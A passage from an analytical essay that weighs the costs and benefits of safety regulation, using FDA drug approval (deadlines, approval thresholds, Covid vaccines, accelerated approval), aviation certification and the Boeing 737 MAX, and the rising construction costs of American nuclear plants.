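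The FDA said it could not reproduce Carpenter's numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the great majority of drugs are approved at or just before the deadline anyway (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). An FDA economist, Clark Nardinelli, wrote to the journal about the errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, said the FDA's records were missing some too, and published corrected figures (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

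| | Approved near the deadline (88 drugs) | Other drugs (226) |
|---|---|---|
| **First published** | 14% had safety problems | 3% |
| **Corrected** | 15% | 5% |

The corrected comparison is about 13 of 88 drugs against 11 of 226. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers are so small that a few disputed classifications matter. Throckmorton's objection is also hard to reconcile with Carpenter's count, in which fewer than a third of approvals came near the deadline, so the two sides may have defined that group differently.

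Even if the corrected figures are right, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers probably approve the easiest drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by using calendar dates, which should have little to do with how hard a drug is to judge. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, including deaths.

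This isn't proof, because reviewers might still leave their most doubtful cases until December. But both studies suggest that reviewers find problems in the last weeks of a review if they use that time properly. In a survey, 18 percent of the FDA's medical officers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. User fees paid for more reviewers, which speeds up decisions without making anyone less careful, but the fees also brought the deadlines. Studies of the whole system can't easily separate the effect of the extra reviewers from that of the deadlines.

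### How strict should the test be?

Vioxx treated pain, for which patients had other drugs. The same risk in the first effective drug for a fatal cancer would have been easy to accept. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the calculation by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo that gave 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, shows how much this should change the standard of proof. (Leah Isakov joined them for the 2019 journal version; the figures here are from 2015.)

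They compare two losses per patient, on a scale where 1 is death. H is the harm from taking a useless drug with side effects, which they put at 0.07 for every drug, based on American data on injuries from medical treatment. M is the loss from missing a drug that works, which they take to be the severity of the disease under existing treatment:

```
M = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)
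```

The years count for more if the disability is worse. M is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Once the trial is over, approval is the better choice when

```
(chance the drug works) × M  >  (chance it does not) × H

that is, when the chance that it works is greater than H / (H + M)
```

For pancreatic cancer, the threshold is 0.07 / 0.78, so the FDA should approve a drug with as little as a 9 percent chance of working. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58 percent.

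Montazerhodjat and Lo then look for the best size of trial. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer, but it exposes more people to a drug that may be useless and keeps everyone else waiting if it works. Assuming that half of all drugs tested work, they arrive at these figures:

| Disease | M | Chance of working needed for approval | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
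|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 12% | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Heart disease from blocked arteries | 0.12 | 37% | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 58% | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones for pancreatic cancer, each in a trial of the size shown. With the usual 2.5 percent false-positive rate, the FDA would approve 2 or 3 useless drugs and reject 19 effective ones. If each useless drug approved counts as a loss of 0.07 and each effective drug rejected as a loss of 0.71, the total loss is nearly 14. With a 27.9 percent rate, the FDA would approve 28 useless drugs but reject only one effective one, for a loss of just under 3. In this model, the usual standard is nearly five times as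 harmful to these patients as the looser one.

For prostate cancer, the argument favors more caution in approving new drugs. Existing treatment already keeps most patients alive, so an effective new drug adds less, while an ineffective one can still harm them.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best rate for pancreatic cancer in a trial of the same size would fall to between 8 and 9 percent. A looser standard might itself lower the share of drugs that work, because companies would have more reason to run trials of poor ones. The model also ignores prices and treats every drug as either useless or effective by a fixed amount. But even at 8 percent, the right standard for pancreatic cancer is several times looser than the usual one, and further still from the two successful trials that the FDA has traditionally wanted. In practice,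 the FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence for deadly diseases.

### Covid-19 vaccines: less delay with the main tests intact

A drug company normally studies the results of one stage before paying for the next, and it builds up production near the end. Much of this delay protects the company's money rather than patients, because most drugs fail and the company doesn't want to pay for a factory it may never use.

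In 2020, vaccine developers overlapped these stages. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March, about two months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and began a 30,000-person trial in July. Companies were manufacturing doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the American government took on much of the financial risk. It agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded. It also promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion for their vaccine, which came too late for the American campaign.

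Pfizer's trial had more than 43,000 participants, at least as many as most vaccine trials. Of the 170 who caught Covid-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 had received the placebo. The FDA required at least two months of follow-up for half of the participants, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. It authorised the vaccine on 11 December, 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence appeared. About 3,000 Americans a day were then dying of the disease. The economist Casey Mulligan finds in *Peltzman Revisited* that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits.

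In terms of the inequality, developers cut c, the cost of delay, and left d, the chance of finding a flaw, nearly unchanged. They gave up some long-term follow-up, and full approval of Pfizer's vaccine came only in August 2021. Larger trials might not have revealed the rarest side effects. In April 2021 American officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses, a rate too low for a trial of 40,000 people to be expected to detect.

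The method won't speed up every drug this much. Infections were so common in late 2020 that the trials produced results within months. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug has to wait for patients to decline, and more money can't shorten the wait. Building factories for drugs that mostly fail is also expensive, so governments would have to choose diseases where a few months matter a great deal.

### Accelerated approval: evidence promised for later

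Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to save time by approving a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate, such as a blood test or a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company has to confirm the benefit after the drug is on sale. The rule came out of the AIDS epidemic, where it worked well because blood tests predicted survival fairly well.

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved against its outside committee's advice, shows how this can fail. Biogen stopped its two large trials in 2019 because early results suggested they would not succeed. Biogen then analysed more data and found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and gave Biogen until 2030 to show that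 the drug helped patients. About 40 percent of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without symptoms. Medicare restricted coverage to patients in trials, and few people took the drug. In 2024 Biogen gave it up and ended the confirmatory trial before establishing whether the drug helped patients.

Early approval makes the missing evidence harder to get. Patients are less willing to risk receiving a placebo when they can have the drug, and the company has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. The trial meant to confirm its benefit found none in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew approval in 2023, 12 years after granting it.

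Most accelerated approvals look better than these. The US health department's Inspector General examined 24 drugs in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* and had concerns about three, including aducanumab. The obvious fix is to make an approval lapse on a set date unless the company has produced the evidence. Congress moved partway toward this in 2022, when it allowed the FDA to require that a company start the confirming trial before approval, and to withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails.

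### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The agency's boldest change is a voucher programme, announced in June 2025, for drugs that it considers national priorities. It aims to finish reviewing these drugs in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. By early 2026 it was preparing to admit the 17th and 18th drugs, according to internal documents that Reuters reviewed and Finviz summarised.

Some of the early reviews took longer than planned. WinCountry, a local news site, reports that FDA staff delayed a decision on wider use of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield after a death, and asked about other serious side effects, including a seizure and a blood clot. Staff also spent about two extra weeks reviewing bitopertin, a drug for a blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, because they doubted one of the measures used to judge whether it works. These delays are mildly reassuring because they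 suggest that reviewers can still miss a target date when they find a problem, but they don't show whether a two-month review finds as many problems as a ten-month one.

In January 2026 the agency also published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) explains that this lets researchers state the chance that a treatment works, given the data. Montazerhodjat and Lo's approval rule needs that number. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary on a statistics blog, points out with some disappointment that the guidance's first option for setting the standard of success is to match the usual false-positive rate. A company that chose this option could use the new methods and still have to meet the same standard for a pancreatic cancer drug as for a treatment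 for a mild rash.

The FDA has also become more open. In July 2025 it released more than 200 letters telling companies why it had not approved their applications, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Researchers can now check which problems led the FDA to withhold approval in those cases.

### What would settle the question

The evidence supports a looser approval standard for drugs that treat deadly diseases with no good treatments, and a stricter one for drugs that millions of people will take for mild conditions. It doesn't yet show whether approving drugs too early or too late has caused more deaths overall, because the answer depends on the estimate of deaths from one painkiller and on whether one assumes a slower review would have caught the danger.

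Better records of harm would help most. One review of reporting schemes found they typically miss about 94 percent of side effects. Graham's team instead compared the medical records of Californians who took Vioxx with those of people on similar drugs. If researchers could link prescriptions to hospital and death records for the whole country, they could make the same kind of comparison for every new drug from its first month on sale. More legal power alone may not be enough. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* describes a study of 560 drugs, which found that a 2007 law strengthening the FDA's powers over drugs already approved had not changed the overall time to a first safety action.

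To estimate the harm done by delay, researchers need to follow the drugs that the FDA turned down. Where European regulators approved the same drug, researchers could compare outcomes, both good and bad, for patients there with those for similar Americans who went without it. The FDA's published rejection letters would show whether it had objected to a safety risk, a weak trial or a manufacturing problem.

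Neither kind of record separates the effect of a fast review from the effect of a drug being easy to review. The FDA could separate them by assigning fast reviews by lot, if more drugs qualified than it could handle. If 5 percent of drugs have safety problems after a normal review and 15 percent do after a fast one, about 270 drugs would probably be enough to show the difference, which would take five or six years at 50 approvals a year. If the rate after a fast review were only 10 percent, it would take about 17 years.

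## Aviation: do safety rules pay for themselves?

A plane crash is much harder to overlook than a heart attack caused by a painkiller, so aviation has a far better record of harm than medicine does. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated the chance that a passenger who boards an airliner anywhere in the world will die in an accident or an attack. MIT News' *Study*, a summary of their work, gives these figures:

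| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7 percent a year, or by half every decade. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, but 241 of them were on one Air India flight. Since a single large crash can double the total, the rate of fatal accidents is a steadier measure. It fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, a 1.6-fold improvement in nine years, which is a little slower than halving every decade.

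### How the system works

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an airliner, the factory that builds it, and each finished aircraft. Design approval, called type certification, usually takes several years.

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet, normally those in force on the date of application.
2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
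3. The manufacturer runs the tests. The wing must hold one and a half times the largest load expected in service, for example, and a full cabin of people must get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.
4. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the agency issues a certificate for the design.
5. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every American operator to fix it or stop flying.

For flight controls and other systems, the standard requires any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this limit from a historical rate of about one fatal accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of which came from failed systems. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, so keeping their combined rate below one in ten million hours meant keeping each below one in a billion.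 Less serious failures may happen more often, so the limit for each failure depends on how serious the manufacturer expects it to be.

When an airliner crashes, investigators who don't work for the regulator look for the cause. America's National Transportation Safety Board cannot make rules or punish anyone, and it often criticises the regulator, the FAA. An international treaty obliges other countries to investigate too, but IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that they completed only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. In Africa the figure was 19 percent.

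Crashes are now too rare for the industry to learn much from them alone, so it also studies near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports in 1976. It removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an honest mistake if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year.

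Accidents also led to changes in training. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* describes a 1978 flight that ran out of fuel after communication broke down in the cockpit. The plane crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. Airlines now train crews to speak up and make decisions together.

The same safety rules apply to every airline, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping inspections. The market alone would give airlines less reason to be careful. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a fatal crash cost the average American airline only about 1 percent of its stock-market value. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, which suggests that some skimp on safety when money is short. Will Hunt's 2020 study of AI in aviation found little sign of a race to cut safety in the industry,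 where common rules are in place.

### How much of the gain came from the rules?

Eguiluz and colleagues give regulation much of the credit for an even larger improvement in safety. By their figures, about one flight in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash in 1959, compared with about one in 29 million in the United States or the European Union in recent years. But they don't test how much regulation contributed, and over the same period airlines also switched from piston engines to much more reliable jets and gained better radar and flight simulators. Barnett credits technology, training and regulators together, without estimating how much each contributed.

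It may be impossible to divide the credit for safer flying exactly between rules and inventions, because many rules work by spreading an invention. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Suppose there would be ten such crashes a decade without the device, the device prevents 80 percent of them, and half the fleet would carry it without a rule. Voluntary use would cut the number of crashes to six, and the rule would cut it to two. The rule would prevent those four additional crashes only because the device had been invented.

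Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much airline safety depends on things other than aircraft design. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the first two, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million. In the third it was 36.5 times as high, or about 1 in 2.2 million, which is worse than the world average for 1998–2007. Airlines in all three groups buy from the same few manufacturers, so much of the gap probably comes from maintenance, training, airports and enforcement. But some airlines in poorer countries fly older aircraft, and sorting countries by safety record guarantees some gap.

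Airlines on IATA's audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. This could mean that audits reduce accidents, or that well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit.

### The Comet: two pauses, one of them useless

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed after ten weeks, although nobody had found the actual cause. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

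The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate. Researchers at Farnborough put a whole aircraft in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure, as happens on every flight. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including those the aircraft had actually made. Repeated stress had started a crack at the corner of a window. In the inequality, d was close to zero for the first pause and close to one for the second, because only the second included a test that could reveal the flaw.

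De Havilland had tested for this kind of damage in 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. The test section survived well over 10,000 cycles, but engineers had earlier pumped it up to twice its working pressure. This stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to cracking than in a normal Comet, so the test gave false reassurance.

De Havilland lost its lead because of the disaster. Its redesigned Comet 4 began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed three weeks later. De Havilland built fewer than 80 Comet 4s, while Boeing built more than 800 707s. The 707 was larger and faster and might have won anyway, but Boeing had also learned from the Comet's failures without bearing the losses. The Comet is therefore a good example of the disadvantages of going first, but weaker evidence that a more cautious de Havilland would have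 dominated the market.

### A limit that loosened as the evidence came in

From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured by flying time on one engine. This ruled out most direct ocean routes. Jet engines proved much more reliable than piston engines, and in 1985 the FAA began allowing qualified airlines 120 minutes. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 and has allowed longer times for some aircraft since 2007.

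Each step depended on a measured record. For 120 minutes, crews could have to shut down that type of engine in flight no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours, and for 180 minutes no more than 0.02 times. A simple calculation shows why this number matters so much. Let r be the hourly chance that an engine shuts down, T the length of the flight in hours, and t the hours needed to reach an airport on one engine. If the engines fail independently, then

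```
Chance of losing both engines  ≈  2 × r × T × r × t

For an eight-hour flight, up to three hours from an airport:
  one shutdown per 5,000 engine hours:     about 1 in 520,000 flights
  one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours:    about 1 in 52 million flights
```

If the engines on a twin-engine jet fail independently, making each one ten times as reliable makes losing both a hundred times less likely. But the same maintenance mistake can affect every engine. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost their oil. The crew restarted one and landed in Miami. The rules for long flights over water therefore limit when one mechanic can work on both engines of a twin-engine jet during the same maintenance visit.

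This restraint worked well because airlines could collect the evidence safely. Twin-engine jets flew millions of hours near airports, where losing an engine was rarely a disaster, and those hours showed how the engines would perform over an ocean. The 60-minute limit probably lasted too long, since other countries already allowed 90 minutes. But the later steps had clear conditions for relaxing the limit, and twin-engine aircraft have replaced four-engine ones, which burn more fuel, on most long routes.

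### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace its 737, which dated from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks, Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead, a version it called the 737 MAX.

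The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher. This tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to bring it back down.

Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required such training, so Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS look minor. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The company later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training was required.

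MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, a vane on the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The rules do not allow a single failed part to destroy an aircraft. But Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

Boeing itself did much of the checking on the MAX. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer certify parts of a design on the agency's behalf, partly because they know the design best. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general. In a survey that year, 39 percent of responding Boeing employees who did this work said they perceived undue pressure.

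On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157.

Between the crashes, the FAA had estimated that the flaw would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. That is one every two or three years over several decades, and the fleet was still small. The expected number over the few months needed for a fix was therefore only a fraction of one crash, while grounding the MAX would cost billions. The FAA's mistake was to assume in its estimate that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, much the same assumption on which MCAS had been certified.

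The American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing put its direct costs at about $20 billion, and customers cancelled hundreds of orders. In 2019 Boeing delivered 380 airliners and Airbus delivered 863. If Boeing had instead given the Southwest discount of $1 million on each of 5,000 aircraft, it would have lost $5 billion. Connecting MCAS to both of the aircraft's sensors would have cost far less. In this case, caution would clearly have saved Boeing money.

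Yet airlines kept ordering from Boeing. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports 1,555 orders for that model alone. Passengers may want a careful manufacturer, but airlines have only two large ones to choose from. Airbus had sold its production years ahead, so airlines that wanted to switch faced a long wait.

### What the FAA requires of Boeing now

The FAA took over the final check of each new MAX in 2019 and of each 787, a larger Boeing jet, in 2022. It also capped MAX production at 38 a month after a panel blew out of a nearly new aircraft in January 2024. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that they reached similar findings, and the FAA returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. By then the FAA had raised the production cap to 47 a month.

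The alternate weeks were an unusually direct test of delegation, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching. The test covered only whether Boeing could judge the condition of a finished aircraft. The flaw in MCAS was in the design, so a MAX built exactly to that design would have passed inspection.

Design rules have also become stricter. The MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026 after nearly 1,000 test flights, is the first airliner to comply fully with a 2020 law that requires more thorough assessments of safety and of how pilots respond. Its new system helps detect false readings like those that triggered MCAS. Airlines have until October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, to update older MAX aircraft.

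The smaller MAX 7 won approval in August 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) lists changes the FAA required, including better cockpit alerts and a redesign of the engine anti-ice system to stop it overheating. Other MAX models had been flying with the overheating problem, and their pilots had been told to limit use of the system. Withholding approval therefore protected future MAX 7 passengers and also gave Boeing a reason to finish a repair that the whole fleet needed. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

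### The ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government produced more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test whether the public would tolerate them. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission.

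The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the ban on supersonic flight over land, explains why the agency imposed it. Researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor, so the agency restricted speed. It acknowledged at the time that supersonic flight without a boom on the ground might become possible.

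A very strict noise limit would have protected people just as well. It would have kept the aircraft of the 1970s below the speed of sound over land, but rewarded anyone who found a quieter way to fly. Under a speed limit, a company that solved the noise problem couldn't sell an aircraft for ordinary supersonic service over land. One practical advantage of the speed limit was that pilots can read their speed from an instrument, whereas the boom on the ground varies with the weather.

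In the right weather, a supersonic aircraft can keep its boom from reaching the ground by flying high enough and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves back up before they reach the surface. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban that June. In July 2026 the agency proposed allowing supersonic flight if the pressure from the boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, compared with about 2 for Concorde. It also plans a rule on takeoff and landing noise and aims to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

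It's hard to say how much the ban cost. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the FAA issued the ban, and rising oil prices soon made an aircraft that burned so much fuel even less attractive. The ban probably mattered more later, by discouraging research into quieter designs. The FAA expects repeal to save $2.4 million in paperwork, but this estimate leaves out the value of aircraft that companies never developed. The agency revisited supersonic noise rules in 1986, 1990 and 2020 and kept the speed limit each time. The limit on twin-engine flights was loosened when engines met a published standard, but the supersonic ban had no such standard or review date.

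### What would settle the question

The safety rules may have a very large benefit. Airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year. About 14,000 of them would die each year at the 1968–77 risk, compared with about 365 at the 2018–22 risk. The US transport department values preventing a death at about $13 million, which makes the improvement worth roughly $180 billion a year. If the rules cost $45 billion a year (an invented figure), they would pay for themselves if they produced a quarter of the improvement. At $4 million per life, which is perhaps more realistic as a worldwide average, they would have to produce about 80 percent of it. Both calculations overstate the number of deaths prevented, since fewer people would fly if flying were still that dangerous.

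Countries often adopt the same requirement years apart, so researchers could estimate the rules' share by comparing them. The United States required large airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment by the end of 1993, and Europe followed in 2000. Collisions are too rare to compare, but radar records of near misses might be enough. To test whether delegation weakens design checks, the FAA could redo a random sample of the work it delegates, without telling manufacturers in advance which parts it will check. It should look especially at how severe manufacturers judge each possible failure to be, since that was where the MAX's certification went wrong.

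Manufacturers would also have to disclose what they spend on certification and how much of that they would spend without the rules. Even a large sum may add little to the price of an aircraft. If the rules add $5 billion to the cost of developing a jet and the manufacturer sells 5,000 of them, each one costs $1 million more, or about 2 percent of a $50 million price. Reactor builders have rarely been able to spread such costs over so many copies of one design.

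## Nuclear power: can safety rules make a safe technology unaffordable?

American utilities built more than 100 power reactors but seldom made many copies of one plant, and reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. At that rate, a plant that initially cost $1 billion would cost about $4.6 billion after two doublings. Published forecasts usually assume that each doubling will cut costs by 1 to 10 percent.

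An average across designs could hide improvements within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked at each of the four standard designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules?

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost items for a standard Westinghouse plant in 1976 and 1987. The reactor design was the same in both years. Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase in cost. These cover work that supports construction, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, rather than the plant's physical parts.

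The 72 percent may include costs that regulation did not cause, because redrawing a plan counts as an indirect cost whether a regulator changed a rule or a manager made a mistake. The government database behind these figures listed a mixture of causes, including the spread of safety rules, the industry's reaction to them, repeated redesign and low morale among workers.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the causes of rising costs for one part of the plant, the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that holds in radioactive material after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the rise to safety staff directly interfering with construction, for example when inspections held up work.

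This figure covers only the containment building, which made up just 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. People often misread it as covering whole plants. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites the study as finding that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. Those dates also differ from the study's.

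Even for that building, 30 percent is a low estimate of what safety cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the switch to a much thicker steel shell as research and development, although engineers made the change partly so that the reactor could cool itself in an emergency. They also put some of the delay from stricter quality checks in that category.

Their data also begin in 1976, after much of the growth in regulation. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new rules. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. So regulation probably explains well over 30 percent of the long-term rise, though nobody has a reliable figure for whole plants. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that progressive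 supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation had any significant effect on its cost. That denial is hard to reconcile with this evidence.

Management also affected costs. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates for two American plants of the same size, under the same regulator, that would have opened in 1987. The estimates were $1.46 billion and six years for a well-run project, and $2.53 billion and just over eight years for a typical one. In the paper's model, designers and managers caused 41 percent of the extra cost and the regulator caused 22 percent. These shares depend on assumptions about how competent each party was, and they exclude whatever the rules had already added to the cost of the well-run plant.

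In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose fastest in the United States and much more slowly in France, while in South Korea they fell by about half over several decades. All these countries regulated their reactors, so strict safety rules do not inevitably make reactors as expensive as American ones. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls the American increase a policy choice.

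France had one national utility, which ordered 58 reactors in a few standard series from a single manufacturer. But this advantage didn't last. In 2007, after years without starting a reactor, France began building a new design at Flamanville. It took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate.

The South Korean figures need more caution because they come from the utility and were not independently audited. In 2012 investigators also found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of South Korean reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from skipping checks. Still, several countries now build far more cheaply than the United States. China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build plants for under $3,000 per kilowatt of capacity, according to MIT. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia,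 at $11,000 per kilowatt, and the cost later rose further.

### Rules that changed during construction

A new rule costs much more if construction has already begun. IFP gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. Engineers who know about the pipe beforehand design a hole for it. If the beam is already installed, they have to calculate whether it can take a hole, and they may have to move the whole piping system, which could interfere with other work. Up to 5,000 people may be working on the site, and some of them will have to stop until the engineers decide.

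Delay also adds interest. Suppose a utility has borrowed $5 billion at 10 percent for a plant that is nearly finished. Each month's delay costs it about $42 million in interest. A safety improvement that needs $1 million of parts and labour would cost $43 million if it delayed the opening by a month, but $1 million if it had been in the original design. The improvement prevents the same harm either way, but c in the inequality is 43 times as large because the rule came late in construction.

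American builders faced many such changes in the 1970s. When two parts got in each other's way at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers had to record the problem, send it to an engineer, and wait for an approved drawing. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. In a 1980 survey, workers on nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to waiting for tools and materials, 8 to crowding and other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. In the model by Forsyth and colleagues, rework accounts for 48 percent of the extra cost of the typical plant.

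Regulators had good reasons for some of the changes. Early designers ignored earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled many of a reactor's safety systems. Continuing to build plants with the same weakness would have been reckless. But in the 1970s American regulators often failed to separate faults that needed fixing at once from improvements that could wait for the next design.

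Settling the rules beforehand helps only if the builder has also finished the design. Since 1989, American companies have been able to get a reactor design approved in advance, then get a single licence to build and operate the reactor. The owners of the two new Vogtle reactors used this system and expected to pay $14 billion, but they paid more than $30 billion.

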